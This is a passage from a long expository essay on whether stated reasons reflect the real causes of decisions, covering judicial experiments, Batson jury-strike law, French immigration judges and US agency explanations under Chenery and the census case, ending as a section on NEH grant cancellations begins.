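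Of the twenty judges who discussed the precedent, ten followed it and ten avoided doing so. Among judges whose defendant was the Serbian general, all five who discussed the precedent favouring conviction followed it, while five of the six who discussed the precedent favouring acquittal did not. One of those five called the passage favouring acquittal *dicta*, meaning remarks the earlier court had not needed for its decision. Another objected that the defence had taken it out of context, and a third that it was not a full discussion of aiding and abetting. Yet one judge who upheld the Serbian general's conviction conceded that the passage rejecting specific direction was also dicta, and wanted to make it binding law.

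Part of this contrast is legitimate, because the precedent favouring acquittal contained only a passing definition, while the other analysed the disputed point at length. But three of the six judges who discussed that stronger precedent in the Croatian general's case declined to follow it. One explained that the officer in the earlier case had been at the scene of the crimes, which is a valid legal distinction.

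Comparing the two groups shows that the defendant's character affected some votes, but a reader could not tell this from any one of the opinions. In many cases his character probably made no difference. The seven judges who upheld the Croatian general's conviction, for example, would presumably have upheld the other defendant's as well.

The experiment has some problems. Three judges seem to have pressed the wrong button, because they gave reasons for the opposite result. With those votes corrected, 14 of 15 judges upheld the Serbian general's conviction and 9 of 17 upheld the Croatian general's. Chance would produce a gap that large, 40 points, only about 2% of the time. A few judges complained that they had too little time, and one wrote that the outcome could have been completely different with the usual period for review. The two versions also differed in more than the general's manners.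 The Serbian general had armed the forces besieging Sarajevo, and judges may have remembered more about that siege than about the fighting in Mostar, which was part of the Croatian general's case. If so, the gap was partly due to background knowledge rather than dislike, but the judges still left that influence out of their reasons.

### How well the result holds up

The defendant had a smaller effect in a larger study. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, gave the same appeal to judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India, and added the American results, for a total of 299 judges. They upheld the unsympathetic general's conviction nine percentage points more often than the other defendant's, a borderline statistically significant difference. Since this average includes the large American gap,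 the average gap in the other countries must have been smaller.

The precedent also appeared to have little effect. Outside the United States, some judges received a disguised version of the tribunal's real decision to acquit on the same facts, which is about as strong as a precedent can be. They upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges who received the precedent favouring conviction. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the difference was eleven points, but that could also have been chance. A judge's citation of a precedent is therefore weak evidence, at best, that the precedent influenced the result.

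Precedents can still matter. Spamann and colleagues note that American courts have uniformly followed the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. Everyone agrees on what the ruling requires, and a lower court that ignored it would expect to be reversed. Spamann and colleagues' doubts concern the more common situation where judges cite older cases that do not quite settle the point.

*Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024) reports a later, preregistered experiment in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. The experiment found no evidence that sympathy for a party affected the rulings, and at best weak evidence that the law did. So it is uncertain how often an irrelevant feature of a litigant changes a judge's decision when the judge has full legal materials and most of an hour.

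Experiments with short summaries of cases have found such influences more readily. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) gave judges brief descriptions of cases and varied legally irrelevant facts about the litigants, which changed the judges' decisions. By contrast, *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?* (Kahan and colleagues, 2016) tested 253 sitting judges who were as divided as the public on issues such as climate change and marijuana. Liu reads the results as evidence that legal training protects judges from political bias, though only when the task involves legal reasoning. Judges may well have learned to guard against their politics while being less alert to whether they like or dislike the person in front of them.

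Researchers often use law students in place of judges, who are hard to recruit, but that seems to be a mistake here. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students followed the law rather than their sympathies in their decisions, and the judges did the reverse. The two groups also wrote different kinds of reasons. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that we are likely to learn much about courts only from fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges.

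### How judges justify a biased result

Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, confirmed that irrelevant facts could sway Chinese judges, then examined how the judges justified their decisions. The judges interpreted legal concepts and vague standards broadly or narrowly, and found that a law did or did not apply. They also inferred or denied that one event had caused another or that anyone could have foreseen it, and drew different conclusions from the same facts.

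Each of these steps is part of a judge's normal work, so a reader can't object to it in a single opinion. Judges have to decide whether a driver could have foreseen an accident, and reasonable judges will disagree. The judges in this study resemble the participants in Uhlmann and Cohen's police chief experiment, who changed their hiring criteria to favor the male candidate and could each defend the criterion they ended up with. To detect this in a judge, one would have to check whether the judge found accidents foreseeable mainly when the driver was unpleasant, which requires comparing many rulings and is at least possible when opinions are published.

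### Reasons written before the ruling

The realists' account assumes that judges decide before they start writing, but many judges say this is not always so. Patricia Wald, a US appeals judge, wrote in 1995 that judges fairly often change a planned rationale, and sometimes even the result, because "it just won't write". Posner also thought that writing tests a decision, since reasoning that seemed sound in the head may look half-baked on paper. This can fit with Posner's other view, because a judge can begin with an intuition and still drop it when the argument for it fails.

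Liu tested directly whether it matters if judges write their reasons before or after ruling. Chinese judges considered a claim against a poor man who had hit a pedestrian with his motorcycle while rushing his wife to hospital to give birth. The pedestrian spent 56 days in hospital and lost a lot of income. The law required full compensation, but the man's circumstances invited sympathy. One group of judges wrote reasons and then ruled, while the other ruled first and wrote reasons on the next page.

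Among the 37 judges who wrote their reasons before ruling, 24 ordered full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 who ruled first. The average award was about 183,000 yuan in the first group and 138,000 in the second. Both groups had to write reasons, so the difference must come from the order. The judges who ruled first were also more confident that they were right (69% versus 56%). This looks like the defensive bolstering that Lerner and Tetlock describe, in which people who justify a settled position become more attached to it.

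In another experiment, 145 judges decided the case of a woman who used her car to chase three robbers and killed one of them. They had to choose between lawful self-defence and manslaughter. Some also learned that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day, which had no bearing on the question.

| Procedure | Average sentence without the bribe | Average sentence with the bribe |
|---|---:|---:|
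| Rule at once | 0.74 years | 2.04 years |
| Write reasons, then rule | 0.62 years | 0.96 years |
| Wait one minute, then rule | 0.65 years | 0.98 years |

The bribe added more than a year to the sentence when judges ruled at once, and about four months under the other two procedures. The same judges also sentenced a thief, and some of them learned that he had a recent conviction for theft, which Chinese law treats as a ground for a longer sentence. Knowing this added roughly a year under all three procedures, so writing did not simply make judges ignore whatever might provoke them.

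These results are only suggestive. Each group had about 25 judges, and the evidence that writing reduced the bribe's effect was marginally significant. The bribe's effect on the conviction rate was not significant under any procedure. Still, it is striking that 73% of the judges answered "never" or "only in extreme circumstances" when Liu asked whether their feelings about litigants influenced their decisions in practice.

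*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), the published version of this research, adds an experiment in which judges left the writing of reasons to somebody else, which strengthened their biases. This matters in American courts, where law clerks draft many of the opinions. A judge who votes and then asks a clerk for an opinion loses the chance to discover, while writing, that the reasons don't support the result. The clerk has to defend the judge's result and may not know what led to it.

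*Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments on whether having to give reasons affects people's willingness to depart from a formal rule when following it would be unfair. According to Katz's research page, *Judicial Decision Making*, written justifications moved decisions towards the formal rule and away from a general sense of fairness.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the case. A judge can easily explain a decision that follows a formal rule by quoting the rule and applying it. A judge who wants to spare someone from a harsh rule has to explain why this person deserves an exception and others do not. If that is hard to put into words, a duty to give reasons will discourage mercy along with prejudice. Liu counts full payment by the motorcyclist as the correct result, but some people would think the more lenient judges decided better.

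In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) have since compared people with three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now old. Across about 50,000 decisions, requiring reasons had little effect on what the models decided. Models instructed to follow the law largely ignored fairness in both their decisions and their reasoning. A court using such a model could not assume that requiring reasons would discipline it as it seems to discipline people.

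### How much depends on timing

Having to write reasons may affect a judge's decision even if the judge writes them afterwards, as long as the judge expects to write them. In Tetlock's murder experiment, expecting to justify a verdict was enough to remove a bias. The judges in the war crimes experiment wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict, as Liu points out, but the invitation letter and the instructions had both told them beforehand that they would have to. There was still a gap of some 40 points between the two generals.

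One possible explanation is that the judges were anonymous and had nobody to answer to. However, when Liu told judges that law students would discuss their decisions and reasoning, it made no detectable difference. In that experiment, 16 of 25 judges awarded full compensation, compared with 18 of 29 who were not told this. Perhaps anonymous discussion by students puts too little pressure on judges. Or judges may benefit from writing early but gain little from merely expecting to write.

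If the one-minute pause works about as well as writing reasons, the benefit may come from extra thought, and the reasons themselves may be unnecessary. But the judges in the war crimes appeal had most of an hour, and many of them still treated the two generals differently.

A better explanation may be that writing restrains judges only when the result they want is hard to justify. In the motorcycle case, the law fairly clearly favored full compensation, so a judge who began by writing soon had to deal with that. In the war crimes appeal, each side's brief contained a respectable argument, so judges could probably have written an opinion justifying either result. Katz (2025) gives this explanation some support. In two studies with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners, sympathy swayed participants less when they had to follow the plain meaning of a law than when they could consider its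 purpose or good policy. But Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that precise rules constrain judges more than vague standards do, which counts against the explanation. None of these experiments varied both the order of writing and the clarity of the law, so the explanation remains a guess.

The experiments on timing also measured rulings, not whether the reasons were faithful. Thirteen of the 37 judges who wrote first still awarded the injured pedestrian less than full compensation. They may have written openly about the birth and the man's poverty, or cited a technical ground and left out their sympathy. Having to write reasons can improve a judge's decision, but the published reasons may still omit an important cause of it.

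Writing the opinion before the ruling is final can lead to a faithful opinion. If a judge would have ruled the other way had the argument failed, the argument was one of the causes of the ruling. The clearest examples are the judges Wald describes, who abandon a result because they cannot justify it. But the published opinion contains no sign of the abandoned draft, so a reader cannot distinguish it from an opinion by a judge who would have reached the same result whatever the argument.

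### Reasons in a French immigration court

In 2006, Cohen studied judges in a French administrative court who, unlike judges in laboratory experiments, had careers at stake. She and her colleagues watched ten days of deportation hearings and interviewed seven judges. In each hearing, a single judge confirmed or annulled a deportation order issued by the prefecture, the local office of the national government.

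Cohen asked the judges whom they wrote for. One judge, who had been on the bench for six months, called it a "legal fiction" that the reasons were for the claimant. She said they were above all for the prefecture, especially when she was ruling against it. All seven judges disliked it when the prefecture successfully appealed their decisions. They did not much mind appeals by claimants, because most claimants who could afford to appeal did so anyway.

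The court's chief judge made this worse. He graded his 34 judges every year, and because there were so many he relied mainly on the number and nature of the appeals against their decisions. He read an opinion only if somebody had appealed it. Another judge had responded by giving more reasons than necessary, and boasted about it. He explained that the prefecture could easily attack a three-line opinion but had to answer every argument in a two-page one.

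Cohen concludes that a duty designed to protect citizens from arbitrary power had partly become a way for judges to protect themselves. When a judge lengthens an opinion with every argument that might deter an appeal, it becomes harder to tell which of them decided the case, even if the opinion contains nothing false.

To save time, a third judge drafted a rejection before each hearing by copying passages from a database of reasons. He prepared the rejection because it was the longer document. A judge who confirmed a deportation order had to answer every argument the claimant had raised, while a judge who annulled one had to give only a single ground. If the hearing changed his mind, he deleted what he no longer needed.

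He annulled about 20% of the orders, compared with roughly 25% for the court as a whole. Cohen reasonably suspects that the drafts influenced him, though the judge may only have been stricter than his colleagues or had weaker cases. Liu's experiments seem to support writing reasons before deciding, as this judge did, but he started with a finished draft of a rejection, while Liu's judges started without a result. Writing early probably doesn't help much if the judge writes for only one side.

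Some reasons in the same court did help the claimants. One man facing deportation to Algeria lived with a French partner and helped care for her children. The judge thought that deporting him would interfere with his family life, but the law required the judge to assess the order as of the day the prefecture issued it. That was ten months earlier, before the couple had moved in together. The judge upheld the order and planned to explain this in detail, so that the man would realize he would have a much better chance of overturning the next one. Like a good refusal letter, the explanation would identify the fact that decided the case and what had changed since. The judge had given Cohen the same reason in private on the day of the hearing, so it was at least sincere.

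## Lawyers' reasons for removing jurors

When lawyers choose a jury in the United States, a judge may have to decide whether a lawyer's stated reason for removing someone was the real one. Either side can have a potential juror dismissed *for cause* by persuading the judge that the person is biased. In nearly every state, each side can also remove a limited number of people without explanation. Lawyers use these *peremptory strikes* when they suspect bias but cannot prove it.

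Lawyers can also use peremptory challenges to remove people because of their race. In *Swain v. Alabama* (1965), the Supreme Court accepted that this could violate the Constitution, but lower courts took the ruling to require proof of a pattern across many trials. The defendant lost, although no Black person had served on a jury in the Alabama county for 15 years and over a quarter of its eligible citizens were Black, according to The Jury Expert's *On the Obstacles to Jury Diversity* (2009).

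### The three steps

The U.S. Supreme Court lowered this burden in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), where a prosecutor had struck all four Black people in the jury pool. A defendant can now rely on the strikes in a single trial. The defendant must first point to facts that suggest race influenced a strike, such as a series of strikes against Black people. The prosecutor must then give a race-neutral reason, and cannot simply deny having a racial motive or say that Black jurors would probably favour a Black defendant. Finally, the judge decides whether the defendant has proved deliberate discrimination. Later rulings applied the same procedure to defence lawyers and to strikes based on sex.

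A lawyer has to give a reason for a strike only if somebody objects, so the reason comes after the strike, often within minutes. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Batson v. Kentucky* that unconscious racism might lead a prosecutor to see a Black person as "sullen" or "distant" but not a white person who behaved identically. He added that a judge with the same bias might accept the explanation. Marshall wanted to abolish peremptory strikes altogether.

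The U.S. Supreme Court's *Purkett v. Elem* (1995) made the second step very easy to pass. In a robbery trial, a Missouri prosecutor had struck a Black man because of his long, unkempt hair, moustache and beard. A federal appeals court held that the prosecutor needed at least a plausible reason to think these would affect his work as a juror. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the reason given at the second step need not be "persuasive, or even plausible", as long as it is not racial. A judge can still reject a silly reason at the third step, but the burden of proving discrimination stays with the person who objects to the strike.

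The Court criticized the appeals court for asking whether the motive was reasonable instead of whether it was genuine. A plausible explanation differs from a faithful one in the same way, and the Court was right that a foolish reason can be faithful, since some lawyers probably do distrust beards. But a judge at the third step often has little evidence beyond how convincing the reason sounds, so a lawyer who gives a sensible but false reason may do better than one who gives an odd but true one. Justice Stevens, who dissented, asked why "the juror had a beard" should satisfy the second step when "I had a hunch" would not. He also noted that the trial judge had never assessed whether the prosecutor's explanation was credible.

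### Switching the jurors' race

Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, tested how people explain strikes that race has influenced. College students, law students and practising lawyers played the prosecutor in the trial of a Black man for robbery and aggravated assault. They had one strike left and had to use it on one of two prospective jurors. *Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Race-Based Peremptory Challenges* (Kennard, 2011) describes one as a journalist who had written about police misconduct and the other as an advertising executive who was sceptical of statistics. The executive's scepticism was a drawback for the prosecution, which relied heavily on DNA evidence. Some participants read that the journalist was Black and the executive white, and the rest read the reverse.

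Morrison, in *Negotiating peremptory challenges*, gives the results:

| Potential juror | Struck when Black | Struck when white |
|---|---:|---:|
| Journalist | 77% | 53% |
| Executive | 47% | 23% |

Each participant struck one of the two prospective jurors and kept the other, so both rows show the same 24-point effect. Participants rarely mentioned race. As their most important reason, 96% cited either the journalist's familiarity with police misconduct or the executive's doubts about statistics, so at most 4% put race first.

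If the two groups of participants were otherwise alike, at least 24 of every 47 strikes against the Black executive, or about half, would have fallen on the journalist had the races been reversed. For the Black journalist, the minimum share is just under a third. The other participants who struck the Black executive or journalist would have done so regardless of race, and may have given an entirely faithful reason. A judge could not tell which strikes depended on race, because participants cited a real fact about the person that would worry any prosecutor in both cases. The experiment also cannot separate pretexts from sincere rationalizations.

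In a later experiment, Kennard found that race also influenced practising lawyers, but in the opposite direction, and they struck the white person more often. Race was less likely to affect their strikes after an explicit warning about *Batson*. If that result is right, the duty may improve lawyers' decisions by making them think about race beforehand, even if their stated reasons remain unreliable. But Kennard also describes an experiment by Norton, Sommers and Brauner in which students prosecuting a woman for killing her abusive husband struck women more often than men. Reminding them that the law forbids sex discrimination did not reduce the bias, and it made them better at giving neutral reasons.

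### Strikes in real trials

David Baldus and colleagues studied 317 capital trials in Philadelphia between 1981 and 1997. Prosecutors struck Black people disproportionately throughout, and *Batson* made no visible difference, according to The Jury Expert. This suggests that having to explain strikes did little to deter prosecutors from discriminating.

Judges seldom reject lawyers' explanations. Kennard cites a study of 184 federal appeals decided between 2002 and 2006. Lawyers gave race-neutral reasons in more than three-quarters of the cases, and the courts accepted 79% of these. The courts accepted reasons such as body language and a relative's criminal record. Appeals are not a random sample of trials, so the rate in trial courts could differ.

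Many lawyers probably know that the reasons they give for removing jurors are not their real ones. Baldus concluded that both prosecutors and defence lawyers regarded discrimination by race and sex as a rational and ethical way to protect their clients' interests. Morrison quotes a trial lawyer who admitted that "pretext is the name of the game here". *Whitewashing the Jury Box*, a report on jury strikes in California, argues that training manuals teach prosecutors to conceal race-based strikes.

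The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that prosecutors strike Black people because they expect them to be more sceptical of the police, and not simply out of hostility. Black Americans are, on average, more sceptical. A prosecutor who asks everyone about the police and strikes all the sceptics could give a faithful, race-neutral reason and still end up with a whiter jury. *Batson* forbids prosecutors to skip the question and infer scepticism from a person's race, but a prosecutor who did so could give the same explanation in court.

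### Comparing the people struck with the people kept

Judges can test a lawyer's stated reason without relying on how sincere the lawyer seems. The test relies on Schauer's point that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. A prosecutor who strikes a Black man because his brother has a criminal conviction should have the same worry about a white man whose brother has one. If the prosecutor keeps the white man, the brother's conviction probably did not decide the strike. This is a rough counterfactual test, since the two men will also differ in other ways.

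The Supreme Court relied on such comparisons in *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005). Texas prosecutors had struck ten of eleven Black prospective jurors. *It's Still About Race* notes that the prosecutors' reasons applied equally to white people they kept. The Court did not require the people compared to match exactly, because a lawyer could then defeat the test by listing enough details about each person. It also considered that prosecutors had described the death penalty more graphically to Black people before asking for their views on it, which may have produced the answers the prosecutors later cited as reasons.

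Unequal questioning was also important in *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019). Curtis Flowers was tried six times for the same four murders. *Batson's Blind Spot* (Guo, 2026) reports that over those trials the prosecutor, Doug Evans, struck 41 of the 42 Black people he could have struck. At the sixth trial, Evans asked the five Black people he struck 145 questions in total, and the eleven white people who served 12. He said he struck one woman partly because she knew several defence witnesses, but he did not question white people closely about similar connections. A lawyer who asks only Black people about a weakness will find it only in them, and the written record will contain no white people with the same weakness for comparison. The Court treated the difference in questioning as evidence of discrimination in itself, and ruled 7–2 for Flowers.

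Evans also prosecuted Terry Pitchford, as PBS (2026) reported. A Mississippi jury of eleven white people and one Black person sentenced Pitchford to death for his part in a robbery in which a shop owner died. Evans's office had struck four of the five Black potential jurors. It said that one had returned to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers with convictions for violent offences, and the fourth was, like Pitchford, a young unmarried father. The trial judge declared each reason race-neutral without deciding whether it was genuine. Mississippi's highest court later held that Pitchford had given up his chance to challenge the reasons.

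In *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that conclusion as unreasonable, by five votes to four. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the defence must have an opportunity to argue that the stated reasons "were not the actual reasons", so the legal question is whether the stated reasons are faithful. He added that a comparison with similar white jurors is "often the only way" to prove a violation. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, argued that Pitchford's lawyers had raised only statistics during jury selection, and that one of them had since said she failed to challenge the reasons as pretexts. The majority did not decide whether the reasons were pretexts, and any court that takes up that question will do so some twenty years after the strikes.

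### The notes in the prosecution's file

*Foster v. Chatman* (2016) is a rare case in which a court could compare lawyers' stated reasons with their private notes. In 1987 Georgia prosecutors struck all four Black people who could have served on the jury in Timothy Foster's murder trial. They gave several reasons for each strike, and the judge accepted them. Almost twenty years later, Foster's lawyers obtained the prosecution's file under the state's open records law. Somebody had highlighted the names of the Black potential jurors in green and labelled three of them "B#1", "B#2" and "B#3". The first five of the six people on a list headed "definite NO's" were Black.

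The file contradicted what the lead prosecutor had told the judge about Marilyn Garrett. He had said that he considered her merely questionable and struck her only because a late change in the pool left him with a spare strike, but the file listed her among the "definite NO's". He had also said that she was too close in age to Foster, but she was 34 and Foster was a teenager, and the prosecutors had accepted a white juror aged 21.

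The state argued that the prosecutors had recorded race only so they could answer a *Batson* objection. The Supreme Court did not believe this and ruled for Foster by seven votes to one. Courts had been able to compare the white juror's age since the trial, but none had thought it enough to rule for Foster. The Georgia courts had rejected his claim even after seeing the notes.

A prosecutor's file, like a loan officer's notes, can expose a pretext but rarely a sincere rationalization. A prosecutor who has read about Foster's case also knows not to put evidence of a pretext in writing.

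### Rules that do not depend on sincerity

Some states no longer require judges to work out a lawyer's actual motive for removing a juror. Under Washington's General Rule 37, adopted in 2018, a judge must refuse a strike if an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor in it. The observer is assumed to know that unconscious bias has unfairly kept people off juries. The judge does not have to find that anyone meant to discriminate. Under section 231.7 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, which has applied to criminal trials since 2022, the test is whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would view race, ethnicity, sex, religion or one of several other characteristics as a factor in the strike.

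Both rules list *presumptively invalid* reasons, which a judge must reject unless the lawyer can overcome the presumption. Many are reasons that courts have accepted under *Batson*. The ACLU of Mississippi, a civil liberties group, gives another example from the 1994 capital trial of Willie Manning, where prosecutors said that a potential juror lived in an "extremely bad neighborhood". The lists would cover some of the reasons in these cases but not others:

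| Stated reason | On Washington's list | On California's list |
|---|---|---|
| Brother's conviction (Pitchford) | Yes | Yes |
| Unmarried father (Pitchford) | Yes | Yes |
| Bad neighbourhood (Manning) | Yes, if high-crime | Yes |
| Hair and beard (*Purkett*) | No | Yes |
| Late return to court (Pitchford) | No | No |
| Sceptical of statistics (experiment) | No | No |

Unlike *Batson*, these lists work against sincere rationalizations as well as pretexts, because the lawyer's belief in the reason is no defence. But in the last row, race accounted for about half of the strikes against the Black executive, and the most common excuse for them would not be on either list. A judge could still refuse the strike under the general test, but an observer who saw only one strike and one relevant reason would have little cause for suspicion.

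California partly fills this gap by adding the comparison test to its list. A reason is presumptively invalid if it applies equally to someone from another group whom the lawyer questioned but did not strike. The judge may consider only the reasons the lawyer gave, not others that might justify the strike. Washington addresses Marshall's example of the "sullen" juror by requiring lawyers who object to someone's demeanour to raise it in time for others to check. If neither the judge nor the opposing lawyer can confirm the behaviour, the reason is invalid.

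These rules will block some strikes that had nothing to do with race. A prosecutor may sincerely worry that a man with a brother in prison resents the police, and would strike a white man for the same reason. Blocking such strikes may well be justified, given how badly judges seem to detect false reasons. But the rules govern how a strike looks to a well-informed outsider, so race may still have influenced a strike that passes.

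Arizona went further and abolished peremptory strikes starting in 2022, as Marshall had recommended. A lawyer who wants to remove a juror must now persuade the judge that the person cannot be fair. The lawyer's private motive matters much less, because proven bias justifies the removal whatever prompted the request. The disadvantages are that lawyers must accept jurors whose bias they rightly suspect but cannot prove, and that judges' own prejudices about who can be fair matter more.

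There is much less evidence on what these reforms have achieved than on *Batson*'s weaknesses. A broader rule makes objections easier to win, so a rise in successful objections would not show that juries had changed. A better study would follow the Philadelphia example and compare how often lawyers struck Black and white people before and after the change. Arizona has abolished peremptory strikes, so researchers there would have to compare juries with the pools they came from. Even abolishing strikes cannot help people who never reach the courthouse. According to The Jury Expert, the lists courts use to summon jurors tend to under-represent poorer people and racial minorities, and in some cities as many as 80% of those summoned have failed to appear.

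## Government agencies and the ban on after-the-fact reasons

US federal agencies must give their reasons when they act, whereas lawyers who strike jurors can wait until someone objects. When someone challenges an agency's decision in court, the judge generally considers only those reasons and disregards better ones that the agency's lawyers think of later.

### The managers' shares

The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was reviewing plans to reorganize a company that owned water, gas and electricity businesses, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the final plan, these shares would have become stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC approved the plan on condition that the managers gave up the shares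 for what they had paid, plus 4% interest.

The SEC accepted that the managers had bought openly and at a fair price. It based the condition on rules that courts had developed for trustees, but the Supreme Court found that those rules did not stop managers from buying their own company's shares. The SEC's lawyers also argued that managers control the timing of a reorganization and that the SEC knew from long experience how this could harm investors. Justice Frankfurter, writing for the majority, thought the SEC might have been able to act on that ground. Because it had not, the Court sent the case back.

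Appeal courts are more forgiving of lower courts than of agencies, and will uphold a correct ruling even if the judge gave the wrong reason for it. Frankfurter explained that an appeal court can supply the right legal reason itself, so returning the case would waste time. But Congress had asked the SEC to decide what was fair to investors, and judges who upheld the order on a ground the SEC had never adopted would be making that decision in its place. Stack (2007) adds that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws for reasons Congress never gave, and argues that the stricter treatment of agencies reflects more than distrust of their lawyers.

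*Chenery* therefore controls when an agency must state its reason, but it does not ensure that the reason is the real one. Officials can decide on one ground and publish another. An agency that expects a lawsuit can ask its lawyers beforehand for the most defensible reason. Their rationalization satisfies *Chenery* if they write it even a day before the decision, but not if they write the same text afterward.

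### The agency's file

Judges also examine whether the stated reason makes sense. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed a federal agency's decision to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had concluded that automatic belts might do little good, because people could detach them. The Court overturned the decision because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how they led to its choice.

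To check this, a judge uses the *administrative record*, which should contain everything the decision makers considered, directly or indirectly. McMahon (2026) applied this definition in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a ruling on research grants the government cancelled in 2025. The agency compiles the record itself and usually leaves out internal discussions. Judges rarely question officials about their thinking without strong evidence of bad faith.

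A judge can use the record to test whether an agency's reason fits the evidence. If a safety agency claims that drivers will detach their seat belts, the judge can look for studies that support the claim. The record is much less useful for finding out whether the stated reason was the real one, because officials who have settled on a presentable reason will collect evidence for it.

Requiring agencies to justify their decisions with data may encourage officials to hide political motives. Justice Rehnquist, who partly dissented in *State Farm*, thought a change of administration was "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reassess its programmes, within the limits set by Congress. If officials could give a change of administration as their only reason, they would have less need to present a political choice as a technical one.

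### A question on the census

In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the secretary of commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. Since 1950 only some households had been asked, according to SCOTUSblog. Opponents feared that immigrants would not return the form, and that their areas would then lose seats in Congress and federal money. Ross said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

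WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* reports that Ross told Congress under oath that he had acted "solely" on a Justice Department request from December 2017. His own department's documents contradicted him, and the department evidently wanted the question before it had found a reason for it. According to Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the documents show that Ross began exploring the question soon after he took office in 2017, and that his department tried to get other agencies to request the data before it persuaded the Justice Department to do so. His staff had first approached homeland security and immigration officials, who do not enforce the Voting Rights Act.

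In June 2019 the Supreme Court held that Ross had the power to add the question and that the evidence could support his choice, so the voting-rights reason passed the kind of test used in *State Farm*. But Chief Justice Roberts and the four liberal justices concluded that this reason was "contrived", and the Court sent the decision back. The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019) quotes Roberts as writing that agencies must give "genuine justifications for important decisions". Otherwise, he wrote, judicial review would be "an empty ritual". The government gave up on the question in July, when it had little time left to print the forms.

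Roberts did not require a fully faithful explanation. He accepted that officials often take office with policies in mind, and that a court cannot reject a stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones. Ross's explanation failed because voting rights seemed to have played no real part in the decision. An agency that acts for two reasons can therefore probably publish only the more respectable one. Lenders have less freedom because credit law requires them to name all their principal reasons.

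The Court also did not say what Ross's real reason was. The documents showed that the Justice Department's request did not prompt his decision, but finding out what did would have required different evidence.

### The case against looking for motives

Four justices dissented from the finding that the reason was contrived. Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, objected that the Court had never before overturned an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He argued that officials deserve a presumption of good faith, and that it is normal for them to want a policy before finding support for it. He warned that opponents of almost any decision could now search emails for signs of another motive and delay the policy even if they eventually lost. The three justices also thought the ruling was inconsistent with deferential review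 of agencies' discretionary decisions. Justice Alito argued separately that courts had no authority to review Ross's choice at all.

Thomas was right that it is hard to separate a pretext from ordinary advocacy. A minister elected to build a railway will ask for studies of its benefits, and nobody would call those studies fraudulent. Judges also cannot use the kind of comparisons they rely on in jury cases, because a secretary decides only once whether to add a question to a particular census.

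But the dissenters' approach would allow an agency to invent its reason, as long as it did so early and had data to support that reason. Voters could then spend months debating voting-rights enforcement when the government had some other purpose. Requiring unusually strong evidence, as Roberts did, seems a reasonable compromise, although it favours officials who don't put their discussions in writing.

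### New reasons for an old decision

A year later, the Court considered whether an agency can add reasons itself after it has acted. *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned DACA, which let about 700,000 people who came to the United States as children live and work there. In 2017 the acting secretary of homeland security, Elaine Duke, ended it because the attorney general considered it illegal. A judge found that explanation inadequate and gave the department time to improve it. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the decision in place and wrote a memo that added policy reasons.

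Roberts, again writing for a majority of five, refused to consider the new reasons. An agency can explain its original reasons more fully, or make a new decision for new reasons. Nielsen had kept the old decision, so she had to defend it on Duke's grounds. The majority found those grounds insufficient, partly because Duke had not considered how people had built their lives around the programme. Kavanaugh replied that *Chenery* was aimed at lawyers' arguments in court and should not exclude an explanation from the head of the agency.

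Nielsen did not make the 2017 decision to end DACA, so the reasons she gave in 2018 could not have caused it. Roberts therefore had the better argument if the aim is to learn why the department ended the program. Kavanaugh's objection is stronger for finding out whether the department now has a good reason, because the majority's approach requires officials to repeat a decision they have already defended.

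The main criticism of *Chenery* is that sending a decision back to the agency is often pointless. When the Supreme Court sent the original case back to the SEC in 1943, Justice Black complained in dissent that the Court was merely requiring the SEC to "use more words". The SEC then "reached the same result", according to *SEC v. Chenery Corp* on Casebriefs, a website for law students. This time it relied on its own experience of reorganizations, and the Court upheld the order in 1947.

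Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott's *To the Chevron Station* (1990) found that challengers eventually obtained major changes in about 40% of the cases that courts sent back to agencies. Sending a decision back is therefore more than a formality, but the figure is old, and in most cases the agency largely kept its position. The defensive bolstering that Lerner and Tetlock describe may partly explain why agencies hold to their positions, since by then they have announced their decisions and defended them in court.

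Delay can matter even if officials do not change their minds. The census had a printing deadline, and the administration that wanted to end DACA left office in January 2021 without completing a new decision to do so.

### Grants cancelled with reasons from ChatGPT

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants worth over $100 million in total. Court records confirm that staff used ChatGPT to write reasons for many of the cancellations. Judge Colleen McMahon's ruling of May 2026 describes how they did it.

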